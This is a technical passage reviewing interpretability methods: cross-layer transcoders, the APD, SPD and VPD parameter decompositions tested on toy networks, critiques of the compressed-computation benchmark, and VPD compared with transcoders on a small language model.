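A commenter who had tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active latents were distributed across layers. The change also made the coefficient inside the tanh harder to set, because the lengths of the write vectors varied more. The table above may explain the weak effect. With four equal writes, the change raises the input to tanh from 2 to 4, but the penalty rises only from 0.96 to 1.00, still far below the 3.05 for four separate latents. To penalize each write fully, every layer would need its own tanh term. One informal trial doesn't rule out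 the remedy, but it suggests that summing the lengths inside a single tanh is not enough.

Another proposal is to let each latent write only to a few nearby layers. This would prevent a latent in the first layer from writing the final answer, but would still allow shorter jumps. The XOR network's two steps are in adjacent layers, so the same lookup table would fit inside any window of two or more layers. The limit would also save a great deal of computation: in an 80-layer model, a window of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400.

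Developers could also penalise large differences in activity between layers, though this might force latents to appear in a layer that does very little. They could instead reward latents whose activations track those of real neurons in the same layer, which would tie the CLT more closely to the network's internal states.

Olah's Jacobian penalty would also detect the failure in the XOR network. On a true input, neuron $i$ responds to a change in any of its active inputs, but the CLT doesn't respond to changes in the second layer's input because it has no active second-layer latents. However, the penalty would also penalize CLT latents that work as designed. If an early latent writes a feature that a later MLP reads from the residual stream and writes again, the MLP responds to changes in its input and the CLT does not. Lange and colleagues suspect that this conflict is built into current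 CLTs, because the freedom to write across layers allows both the useful merging and the shortcuts.

They propose an experiment to test, for a particular latent, whether the layers contribute to the same feature independently or the later layer needs the earlier layer's result. A researcher blocks the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote, and leaves the rest of the network alone. The behaviour should survive if the layers contribute independently, but should fail, as it does in the XOR network, if the later layer needs the intermediate result. The block is easy to apply in the XOR network because every value has its own direction in the residual stream. In a language model, the researcher must first find the direction of the intermediate result. A CLT that has skipped the step won't provide that direction, but a PLT might, which is a practical reason to train both.

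## Toy models with known mechanisms for parameter decomposition

The XOR network could expose a missing step because researchers had set its weights by hand. Researchers tested parameter decompositions in a similar way, on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. Braun and colleagues tested APD on three main networks. Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the same three and added harder versions. They report that SPD found the expected parts in every network, but it is now doubtful that the expected parts were the right ones for some of these networks.

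### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test uses the toy model of superposition from Elhage and colleagues. It squeezes its input features into fewer dimensions and then rebuilds them:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

Each feature is absent 95% of the time and otherwise has a value between 0 and 1. One version stores five features in two dimensions, and another stores 40 in ten. $W$ has one column per feature, and in the small version the columns form a pentagon. If each column has length 1.2, for example,

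$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1.20&0.37&-0.97&-0.97&0.37\\0&1.14&0.71&-0.71&-1.14\end{pmatrix}$$

The expected parts are five rank-one matrices, each with one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. The part for the second feature is

$$Z^{(2)}=\begin{pmatrix}0.37\\1.14\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0.37&0&0&0\\0&1.14&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The five parts add up to $W$, and each can replace $W$ when only its feature is present. Suppose only the second feature is present, with strength 1, and every entry of $b$ is −0.45. The full network outputs $1.44-0.45=0.99$ for that feature. Its two neighbours get $0.445-0.45$, which is just below zero, and the other two features get lower values, so the ReLU sets all four to zero. With $Z^{(2)}$ in place of $W$, these four features get −0.45 before the ReLU, and the final output is the same. Singular value decomposition could not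 find the five parts, because $W$ has rank two and the method would give only two components.

The researchers compare the columns of $W$ with the corresponding columns of the components, using MMCS for direction and the mean L2 ratio for length. If a method returned $(0.33,1.02)$ for the second feature, the cosine similarity would be 1.00 and the length ratio about $1.07/1.20=0.89$, so the returned column would point in the right direction but be 11% too short.

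| Network | Expected parts | APD, direction | APD, length | SPD, direction | SPD, length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 5 | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 40 | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 features, with identity matrix | 5 + 2 | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 features, with identity matrix | 40 + 10 | not recovered | not recovered | 1.000 | 1.031 |

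High direction scores are weak evidence here, at least in two dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues gave SPD 20 subcomponents for the small network, and 20 random directions in a plane would score about 0.98. APD's components are full matrices, so a single component equal to $W$ would score a perfect 1 for both direction and length without separating anything. The plot of APD's components is better evidence, because it shows that each component has one large column. The columns of $W$ point to the corners of a pentagon, and SPD's subcomponents have rank one, so no subcomponent could match two columns at once. In the run that Bushnaq and colleagues show, five subcomponents each matched one column and the other 15 had almost no length.

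### A matrix that should stay whole

The last two rows of the table come from a variant that Bushnaq and colleagues built to test for feature splitting. They placed an identity matrix between $W$ and $W^\top$. A transcoder trained on this step could keep adding narrower latents to make its description sparser. A parameter decomposition has less freedom because its parts must sum to the identity matrix.

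In two dimensions, the identity has rank two, so it needs at least two rank-one parts, both of which matter on almost every input. SPD found two in the small network and ten in the large one. Many pairs of rank-one matrices sum to the same identity, so the exact directions of these parts are arbitrary and the parts can be interpreted only as a group. The scores in the table cover only $W$, and SPD recovered its columns as well as before.

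### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

In the toy model of superposition, the network only stores features. Braun and colleagues wanted a network that also computes more functions than it has neurons, and called their attempt the toy model of compressed computation. It has 100 input features, a residual stream of 1,000 numbers and one MLP with 50 ReLU neurons. A fixed random matrix gives each feature a direction in the stream, and its transpose reads out the answers. Each feature is present 1% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1, and the target is

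$$y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$$

The residual connection supplies the first term, so the MLP has to compute 100 ReLU functions. The obvious solution uses one neuron for each of 50 features and leaves out the other 50. The trained network had a lower error than this solution and used several neurons for each feature.

The researchers assess recovery in this network with a plot rather than a single score. The plot compares each neuron's contribution to each feature in the original network with its contribution in the best-matching component. A contribution is how strongly the neuron reads the feature multiplied by how strongly it writes to that feature's output, so a neuron that reads with strength 0.5 and writes with strength 0.6 contributes 0.3.

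Both methods found one part per feature in the MLP's input matrix, and SPD's contributions were closer to the network's. But Bushnaq and colleagues allowed SPD exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix, so it couldn't have found more than one for any feature without missing other features.

APD and SPD decomposed the output matrix differently. APD divided it into about 100 parts, one per feature. SPD used 50 subcomponents that were active together, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single block of rank 50. They think APD's answer was wrong because $k$, the number of active components, was poorly chosen, but they also say they had been unsure beforehand which answer was right. The correct decomposition of the output matrix was therefore not independently known, and the argument for SPD's version is that it reconstructs the network more cleanly.

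Braun and colleagues also tested APD by deleting half of the components at a time. The error rose only a little when they kept the components for the features present in the input, but rose sharply when they deleted those too. Some components partly served a second feature, and deleting them raised the error more when that feature was present. This test supports the claim that most components had specialised in a single feature, whatever algorithm the whole network was using.

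### Functions spread over several layers

The remaining networks do the same task with their neurons divided among several MLPs. The expected mechanism for a feature now includes neurons in every layer, so researchers have to group SPD's subcomponents by the feature they serve.

| MLP layers | Features | Neurons | APD | SPD, input matrices | SPD, output matrices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | One part per feature, with some mixing | 100 parts | One block of rank 50 |
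| 2 | 100 | 25 + 25 | One part per feature, with more mixing | 100 parts across both layers | One block of rank 50 across both layers |
| 3 | 102 | 17 + 17 + 17 | Struggled beyond two layers | 102 parts across all layers | One block of rank 51 across all layers |

SPD could use up to 400 subcomponents per matrix in the two-layer network and 500 in the three-layer one, so here the number of parts it found is real evidence. However, the results depended on the random starting values in both networks. In the two-layer network, the contributions were slightly too large throughout, which Bushnaq and colleagues could not explain.

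None of these networks has attention. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) adapted SPD to a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer and no MLPs. The input contains a special token twice, the second time at the end, and the model must predict the token that followed the first occurrence. It does this in two steps. First, the position after the first occurrence stores the information that the previous token was the special one. The last position then attends to that position and copies its token.

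SPD found one subcomponent in each of the matrices that control where the heads attend, and these were active at the positions where the two steps take place. It needed 11 for the matrix that carries the copied token's identity, probably because a single direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens, and about five of these were active at a time. The output hardly changed, but the first layer's attention pattern had a KL divergence of 0.385 from the original, compared with 0.002 for the second layer. That may be harmless if the patterns differ at positions that don't affect the answer, but Christensen and Smith note that ground truth is hard to establish even for toy transformers.

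### Shrinkage, settings and cost

SPD's improvement on APD is easiest to measure in shrinkage. In the toy model of superposition, APD's components were about 11% and 7% too short, while SPD's were within about 1% of the correct length. APD penalises the size of each component's singular values, which keeps components simple but also shrinks them. Other components must then make up the difference, because the total must still equal $W$. SPD starts with rank-one components, so it doesn't need this penalty and penalises only their predicted importance. If a component's predicted importance falls to 0.95, SPD may scale it down by up to 5%, but the learned component keeps its full length.

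The evidence on sensitivity to settings is less direct. APD was so brittle on its smallest test network that Braun and colleagues had to estimate importance differently for that network alone. Bushnaq and colleagues report that SPD took less tuning and gave the same result with different random seeds on the toy model of superposition, but they don't compare the two methods over the same range of settings.

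SPD can also give poor results if its penalty on importance is too weak or too strong. In the compressed-computation network, a weak penalty left several subcomponents active for one feature. A strong penalty split the output matrix into roughly one part per feature, much as APD had done. It also pushed importances far below 1 and raised the reconstruction error. Researchers can see these warning signs without knowing the correct decomposition.

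SPD needs less memory than APD because its components are smaller. The compressed-computation network has two MLP matrices of 50,000 weights each. Braun and colleagues used 130 APD components, which at full size take 13 million numbers to store. Each of SPD's 200 rank-one subcomponents takes 1,050 numbers, for a total of 210,000. Including the small networks that predict their importance brings this to about 220,000, roughly a sixtieth of APD's total. The gap would grow with wider matrices, since the size of a full matrix grows with the product of its dimensions, while the size of a rank-one subcomponent grows only with their sum.

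### Is the compressed-computation network doing what it seems to do?

Using 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of sparse inputs would be an example of computation in superposition. Braun and colleagues suspected their network might be doing something subtly different, so they chose the name "compressed computation". *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026; first published in 2025) traces the network's advantage to its residual connection.

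With 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions, the directions are only nearly perpendicular. Let $W_E$ be the matrix with one of these directions in each column. The residual connection then delivers $W_E^\top W_E x$ to the output instead of $x$, and the MLP has to correct the difference. Its actual target is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E$$

The off-diagonal entries of $M$ are typically about 0.03 in size, so a feature of strength 1 slightly disturbs all 99 other outputs. This task is easier to score well on, although it looks harder.

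Bhagat and colleagues compared the network with the obvious solution, which computes half of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. An ignored function costs

$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\mathrm{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx=\frac16,$$

so the average over all 100 is 0.0833. When they trained networks without the mixing term on sparse inputs, none did better than this. With mixing, the loss fell below 0.0833, and it kept falling as they made the entries of $M$ larger, up to a size of about 0.03. Braun and colleagues had picked 1,000 dimensions because the network beat the obvious solution there. As the forum version of *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* points out, this happens to give nearly the most helpful amount of mixing.

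Bhagat and colleagues tested whether mixing helps only during training, when it might steer the network to a good solution that also works without mixing. They took a network trained with the mixing term, removed the term and continued training. The loss went straight back to that of the obvious solution.

They have not fully worked out what the network does instead. A plausible explanation is that mixing enlarges the required output along some directions and reduces it along others, so fifty neurons can cover the enlarged half and lose less on the rest. The trained weights fit this explanation, since the neurons read and wrote mostly within the 50 or so directions that $M$ enlarges. Weights built by hand from $M$ alone also beat the obvious solution, but by less than the trained weights did.

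This weakens the benchmark more than the methods. APD and SPD may have described the network's weights correctly, but 100 parts is no longer a known correct answer, because it isn't clear that the network consists of 100 separate ReLU mechanisms. The doubt probably extends to the two- and three-layer networks, which have the same task and kind of residual connection, although Bhagat and colleagues analysed only the one-layer network. The toy model of superposition is unaffected.

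### A replacement that shares its neurons

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, repaired the benchmark with two changes. They removed the residual connection, so that there was nothing to mix, and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. A commenter on the forum version of Bhagat and colleagues' work had suggested that a loss that penalizes large errors more might help.

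The power matters because squared error favours ignoring some features. Suppose one solution has errors of 0 and 1 on two features, and another has an error of 0.8 on both. The first has the lower sum of squared errors (1 against 1.28), but the second has the lower sum of fourth powers (0.82 against 1). In the experiment, training on squared error still gave a network that computed half of the functions and ignored the others. All five higher powers tested, from 2.5 to 8, gave networks that handled the 100 features about equally well. With the fourth power, the loss was about 1/26 of the loss for the best solution without shared neurons.

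In this network, each feature activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 features. The output matrix recovers the feature from the set of active neurons. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another, the largest output was always that of the second feature. They also found that, given the sets, a model with only three parameters (the input weight inside a set, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output matrix) had a loss 1.13 times that of the trained network. They only partly understand the variation in the weights that causes this gap.

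### Do mechanisms add up in the weights?

APD and SPD both assume that a network's weights are a sum of parts, each of which can carry out its own mechanism. Even a network with known mechanisms may be impossible to split this way. Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper and of both papers on compressed computation, calls this assumption weight linearity and has said he is unsure whether it holds in real networks.

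His counterexample is a matrix that multiplies everything by 5, in a network that stores three features in two dimensions:

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5&0\\0&5\end{pmatrix},\quad v_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad v_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\0.866\end{pmatrix},\quad v_3=\begin{pmatrix}-0.5\\-0.866\end{pmatrix}$$

(This $M$ has nothing to do with the mixing matrix above.) A natural split has one part per feature, $5v_iv_i^\top$, which reads that feature and writes it back five times as large. Each part does its own job, but the sum is too big:

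$$5v_1v_1^\top+5v_2v_2^\top+5v_3v_3^\top=\begin{pmatrix}7.5&0\\0&7.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Shrinking every part by a third corrects the sum, but the first part then turns $v_1$ into only $3.33\,v_1$. The other two parts supply the missing $1.67\,v_1$, so every feature needs all three parts. APD's criteria favour leaving this matrix whole, and Heimersheim agrees that this is the right description. In practice, SPD also left the identity matrix whole.

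Nonlinear layers add a further difficulty, because the effect of one weight can depend on another. For example, when $x_1=2$ and $x_2=-1$, the first weight of a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ adds 1 to the output if the second weight is present and 2 if it is deleted. This matters little if the two inputs are rarely nonzero together, but for a general arrangement of weights there is no reason to expect the mechanisms to separate cleanly.

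Heimersheim credits Lucius Bushnaq, first author on the SPD paper, with a weaker condition called mechanistic faithfulness. It requires only that every deletion in the decomposition correspond to some change in the original weights. For a network with mechanisms A, B and C, one set of weights must run only A and B, another must run only C, and so on for every combination. Weight linearity also requires the weights for A and B plus the weights for C to equal the original weights. Under mechanistic faithfulness alone, removing C could involve adjusting the weights that A and B use.

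APD, SPD and VPD satisfy the weaker condition by design, since deleting a part means subtracting it from the weights. Their parts also add up to the original weights, at least approximately, but each part isn't necessarily a mechanism. If a network's mechanisms don't add up, these methods can return large blocks, or parts that only work together.

Transcoders generally meet neither condition, as the same matrix shows. Three ReLU latents that read and write $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ would reproduce $M$ perfectly whenever one feature is present, with only one latent active. Deleting the first latent removes the output for $v_1$ without changing the outputs for $v_2$ and $v_3$. No change to $M$ can do this because $v_1=-(v_2+v_3)$, so any matrix that multiplies $v_2$ and $v_3$ by 5 must also multiply $v_1$ by 5. A transcoder could meet the weaker condition if its latents were the layer's own neurons,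 as an ideal transcoder's would be in the Sparse Transformer, but ordinary training does nothing to ensure this.

Whether weight linearity holds in trained networks that share neurons is still an open question. It clearly held in the toy model of superposition and in a network with weights set by hand, but Heimersheim considered these cases too easy to settle the question. The new network with shared neurons is a better test. In its simplest form, each column of the input matrix and each row of the output matrix belongs to one feature. Splitting the weights by feature would therefore give parts that sum exactly to the original weights, and deleting the parts for absent features would remove only some interference. A version with random input directions is harder because the features no longer line up with columns and rows. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test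 APD and SPD.

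## A parameter decomposition compared with transcoders on a small language model

Researchers can't check a decomposition of an ordinary language model against a known right answer, as they can with a toy network, but they can compare methods on the same model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) uses VPD to decompose a complete language model and compares the result with PLTs and CLTs trained on that model.

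### Five losses

VPD trains the subcomponents together with the network that predicts their causal importance. It minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

$$\mathcal L = 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}} + 0.5\,\mathcal L_{\text{random}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{importance}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal L_{\text{frequency}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal L_{\Delta}$$

The first two losses are the KL divergence between the model's predictions and its predictions with masked weights. An optimiser chooses the masks for $\mathcal L_{\text{adversarial}}$, while those for $\mathcal L_{\text{random}}$ are random. $\mathcal L_{\Delta}$ is the mean squared size of the remainder $\Delta$ and keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to the original weights. The coefficients differ so much because the losses have very different scales.

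The other two losses both depend on how much each subcomponent is needed over a batch of $N$ tokens:

$$s_c=\sum_{\text{tokens}} g_c^{\,p},\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{importance}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{frequency}}=\frac1N\sum_c s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$$

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At first, an importance of 0.1 adds only 1% as much to the penalty as an importance of 1, which makes the optimisation easier. By the end it adds 40% as much, so the penalty is closer to a count of nonzero importances and pushes small values to zero.

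The logarithm makes the frequency loss favour specialised subcomponents. If one subcomponent has importance 1 on 1,000 tokens of a batch, its term is $1000\log_2(1001)\approx 9{,}970$. If two subcomponents instead each have importance 1 on a different half of those tokens, their terms add up to about 8,970, which is 10% less.

An optimiser chooses some of the masks because random ones can miss serious faults. Suppose a decomposition contains 1,000 pairs of subcomponents that cancel each other, where deleting only the first member of a pair raises the output by 1 and deleting only the second lowers it by 1. Under random masks, these shifts mostly offset one another, and the total is typically about 13. An optimiser can shift the output by 1,000 by deleting the first member of every pair. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained with random masks alone, a search could find masks that made the output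 worse than chance.

A full search for adversarial masks at every training step would be too slow, so VPD keeps one set of masks from batch to batch and improves it by three steps each time. In principle, training could leave these masks stuck at a poor solution, making the attack ineffective. The evaluation therefore starts a new search on each batch and runs it for longer.

### The model and the cost of decomposing it

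The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, and Bushnaq and colleagues trained it on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the token embeddings.

| Layer | Subcomponents available | In use | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9,728 | 3,709 | 44.6 |
| Second | 9,728 | 848 | 18.9 |
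| Third | 9,728 | 1,943 | 49.5 |
| Fourth | 9,728 | 3,472 | 92.0 |
| All | 38,912 | 9,972 | 205.0 |

A subcomponent counts as in use if its average importance is above one millionth, and as active on a token if its importance on that token is above zero. On an average token, about 2% of the subcomponents in use are active, or between eight and nine per matrix.

The network that predicts these importances is an eight-layer transformer with a residual stream of 2,048 numbers. Its input is the model's activations at every position, including later tokens. Based on the published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. VPD's training used about 13 billion tokens, a quarter as many as the model's training. By a rough calculation, training this network alone took twice as much computation as training the model.

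The 205 active subcomponents describe what the model uses on a token, but the rule that selects them is in a large network that nobody has interpreted. This makes the explanation less simple, though it doesn't make the subcomponents wrong.

### Output under different masks

The table gives the loss when Bushnaq and colleagues left out the remainder and masked all 24 matrices in various ways.

| Masks | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
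|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks within the permitted range | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The row for importance above 0 shows the result for the explanation people would read, which has about 205 subcomponents per token. Its loss is 0.23 higher than the model's, so the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is about 21% lower. Random masks raise the loss less because they leave the unneeded subcomponents at half strength on average.

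VPD could easily have scored better on the lower rows, since Bushnaq and colleagues report that adding these fixed masks to the training loss gives almost perfect reconstruction. They left the masks out because training with them can find subcomponents that together produce the right output without following the model's computation. That is a good reason to accept a higher loss, but only if the masks they did train on prevent such solutions.

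The paper also compares VPD with an SAE with 16 million latents. The SAE replaced one layer of GPT-4 and recovered 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, while VPD recovered 8 to 27% with the whole model masked. The two models differ enormously in size and training, so the comparison is weak support for VPD.

### Searching for harmful masks

The adversarial test uses a batch of 128 sequences of 512 tokens, and the optimiser must use the same settings for all 128 sequences.

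| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For scale, Bushnaq and colleagues report a KL of 67.2 when all the weight matrices are set to zero. A more useful reference point is a model that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. Its KL would be log 50,277 minus the average entropy of the original model's predictions, or about 8 if that entropy is close to the original's loss. After 160 steps the masked model is therefore far worse than the uniform one, even though the optimiser has changed only what is unneeded according to the importances.

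Bushnaq and colleagues argue that full resistance to such attacks shouldn't be the aim. When a network stores many circuits in superposition, the inactive ones still add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 inactive parts each shift an output by 0.01, up or down at random. The shifts mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. An optimiser that deletes all the downward shifts raises the total to about 50, which ruins the output even if the decomposition is good.

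The test therefore uses the same settings for the whole batch. A part that pushes an output up on one input may push it down on another, so shared settings can't suit every input. If the directions in the example vary at random across 128 inputs, the best shared settings shift the output by only about 3.5 on average. The remaining damage should mostly come from faults that recur across inputs.

The argument about noise therefore doesn't account for the result at 160 steps, because that search was already under the restriction meant to exclude noise. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like, and they suspect that much higher robustness is possible. The attack may overstate the problem, because it scales every subcomponent separately, even when several belong to one mechanism and should be scaled together. The researchers don't know how much difference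 this makes.

Their other defence is that someone who edits a model or studies a circuit will delete parts for a reason, such as removing the ones used in biology texts, and is unlikely to choose a combination that takes 160 steps of optimisation to find. The modest damage from random masks supports this. But Bushnaq and colleagues also want to combine explanations of single inputs into explanations of the whole model. If one set of subcomponents explains one text and another set explains a second text, the two sets together must still give the right output on both. These combinations are neither random nor adversarial, so neither test measures them directly. They say it is unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough for this, and suggest that future searches test such combinations.

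### What a gentler test misses

A case study of bracket closing shows why the choice of masks matters. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that would still predict ">", using the importances as masks. They found a graph of 14 subcomponents, but its prediction failed completely under adversarial masks. A search that included adversarial masks gave a much larger graph, with 162 subcomponents for the similar prediction after "u", two tokens earlier.

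The researchers then deleted the output subcomponents of the second layer's attention at the position of "v". In the original model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the larger graph, it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks but stayed at almost 1 with the importances as masks. Testing with the importances alone would have suggested that this attention layer didn't matter. In their forum post about the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say the result casts some doubt on the faithfulness of subnetworks found by other methods.

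This is stronger evidence for adversarial masks than a low KL alone, because it checks the description against a deletion in the original model. However, it covers only one prediction, and the smaller graph correctly identified some of the main pathways.

### Transcoders with their usual training

For the main comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much the loss rose. The PLTs and CLTs used BatchTopK with 8 to 64 active latents per layer and dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents. As usual, they were trained to reconstruct each MLP's output. The comparison did not include VPD's attention subcomponents.

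VPD had a lower loss than both kinds of transcoder at every level of sparsity tested. This held whether sparsity was measured by active units per module, active units per MLP reconstruction or active parameters. The last measure is the least favorable to VPD, since each of its MLP subcomponents has 2.5 times as many parameters as a PLT latent. VPD's advantage therefore doesn't depend on treating a subcomponent and a latent as equally complex.

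The result could depend on training, though, because only VPD was trained to match the model's final predictions. VPD also used about 26 times as much training data as the transcoders, which were trained on 500 million tokens each. More training might have helped the transcoders only slightly, but the comparison doesn't control for computation.

### Transcoders trained on the final output

An appendix to the paper removes the difference in objectives. Bushnaq and colleagues trained new PLTs and CLTs to minimise the KL divergence between the original model's final predictions and those of the model with transcoders. This required a decision about what each transcoder reads, and they tried three options:

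- With clean inputs, every transcoder reads the residual stream of the original model.
- With propagated errors, it reads the stream that the earlier transcoders have already distorted.
- With single layers, only one MLP is replaced at a time.

They then tested the transcoders under the option used in training and under the other options. The table gives the increase in loss for PLTs and VPD. VPD keeps every subcomponent with importance above zero.

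| Method | Tested with clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors | Tested on single layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLT trained with clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 | not given |
| PLT trained with propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best | not given |
| PLT trained on single layers | not given | 0.56 to 0.99 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| VPD | 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

When training and testing used the same objective, the best PLTs matched or beat VPD. With clean inputs, a PLT with only 16 active latents had an increase of 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. Much of VPD's lead in the main comparison therefore came from its training objective, rather than from the fact that it splits weights while PLTs imitate layers.

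The PLTs did far worse when the test differed from their training. An increase of 2.9 in loss means that the typical probability of the correct token fell to about one-eighteenth of what it was. A PLT that had learned what its MLP does would cope better with such a change. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that PLTs trained with propagated errors had learned to compensate for one another's mistakes. This is good evidence against training transcoders on the final output, but it is little evidence about ordinary transcoders, which learn each MLP's output separately. The PLTs trained on single layers are the most similar to ordinary transcoders, and they were also the least fragile.

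VPD's loss was about the same in all three tests. The researchers attribute this to its masks, which cover a random selection of the matrices at each training step, and to the masked model having the same architecture as the original. They see VPD's somewhat higher loss as a tradeoff for faithfulness.

However, a faithful but imperfect decomposition should raise the loss much less when it replaces one MLP than when it replaces all four. The PLTs trained on single layers fit this pattern, raising the loss about four or five times as much for all four layers as for one. VPD raised it by nearly the same amount in both cases. Masking all 24 matrices in the earlier test also raised the loss by only 0.23, less than masking the eight MLP matrices did here. If the two evaluations are comparable, returning some matrices to full strength made the model's predictions worse. VPD's masked matrices may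 therefore also partly compensate for one another's errors, though far less than the PLTs did.

The experiments give less evidence about whether PLTs or CLTs are better. Both fell short of VPD in the main comparison, and both were fragile when the test differed from their training. Bushnaq and colleagues draw no conclusion about which design is better, although all the best results they quote for transcoders trained on the final output come from PLTs. A CLT also has little room to show its advantage in a four-layer model, because it has few later layers to write to.

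### Are the parts easier to understand?

VPD scored poorly in the intruder test when any importance above zero counted as active. When Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances of 0.1 or less, it was competitive with transcoders trained in the usual way and scored better than transcoders trained on the final output.

The cutoff has little effect on the loss, which is a reasonable defence of it, but the researchers varied it only for VPD. BatchTopK already removes weak activations from the transcoders, though not necessarily to the same extent, so a stricter threshold might have raised the transcoders' scores too.

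The loss and interpretability results together make a better case for VPD than either does alone. The transcoders that matched VPD's loss were less interpretable than its subcomponents, and the ones that were about as interpretable had a higher loss.

### More capacity without more parts

Transcoders are prone to feature splitting. To test whether VPD is too, Bushnaq and colleagues trained it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents (about 19,500 to 156,000). The number active at least once in a million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, which is lower than the 9,972 given earlier because the criterion is different. Sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed. The PLTs and CLTs, by contrast, used nearly all their latents at both dictionary sizes.

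Their explanation is that unneeded subcomponents must be harmless at any strength. Suppose the model copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged, so the correct matrix is the identity. A decomposition could instead use 36 narrow subcomponents, one for each of 36 directions spaced evenly around a circle, and treat only the best match as important on each input. With the rest deleted, the output would be nearly right, and only one subcomponent would be active instead of two. Under random masks, however, the other 35 would be active at half strength on average, making the total output about 9.5 times the correct size. The remainder would have to cancel this excess, but the masks scale it independently, and a separate penalty discourages a large remainder.

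A transcoder has no such constraint. Its inactive latents are zero, so adding a narrow latent does not make the output worse on inputs where that latent is inactive.

The steady count is strong evidence that VPD doesn't split its parts merely because it has spare capacity, but it doesn't show that the true number of parts in the model is about 7,000. The count also depends on the frequency loss. Bushnaq and colleagues found that setting its coefficient too low gives fewer subcomponents, each with several unrelated functions.

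A second test compared write vectors between decompositions of different sizes, counting two vectors as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the latents in the smaller PLT, 57.0% had more than one match in the larger one, which is a sign of splitting. For VPD, only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest decomposition had more than one match in the largest. This test is less convincing for VPD, because its subcomponents often have no close match in another run.

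### Different parts from different random seeds

If a model has one correct set of parts, a good method should find the same set each time. Bushnaq and colleagues trained each method five times with different random seeds and measured the MMCS between runs, which here is the average similarity between a component in one run and the closest component in another.

| Components compared | MMCS between runs |
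|---|---|
| PLT latents, usual training | 0.81 |
| CLT latents, usual training | 0.61 |
| PLT latents, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| CLT latents, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| VPD write vectors | 0.48 |
| VPD read vectors | 0.52 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |

VPD was slightly more consistent than transcoders trained on the final output, but much less so than ordinary PLTs. Its subcomponents still resembled each other far more than untrained ones did, which scored about 0.13 for read and write vectors and about 0.01 for matrices. PLTs were more consistent than CLTs under both kinds of training.

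The whole-matrix score is the most relevant for VPD, because a subcomponent needs both the right read vector and the right write vector. The score of 0.28 means that a typical subcomponent is about 74 degrees from its closest counterpart in another run. Attribution graphs of the same prediction may therefore have quite different nodes if they are based on different runs.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much it matters that decompositions from different seeds differ. Neural networks can often implement the same computation in many ways, and one model may have many equally faithful decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues regard mechanistic faithfulness as more important than consistency. If they are right, decompositions from different seeds should still predict the same effects when someone edits the model, and comparing those predictions would be a fairer test than comparing vectors.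 Consistency also doesn't guarantee faithfulness, because a method can make the same mistake every time.

### Attention spread across heads

VPD can decompose attention in the same way as MLPs, which the transcoders here can't do. An attention score depends on a query matrix and a key matrix, and splitting both into subcomponents splits the score into contributions from pairs. If we leave out the adjustment for position, head $h$ gives the score

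$$\sum_{c,c'}(x\cdot v_c)\,\bigl(u_c^h\cdot u_{c'}^h\bigr)\,(x'\cdot v_{c'}),$$

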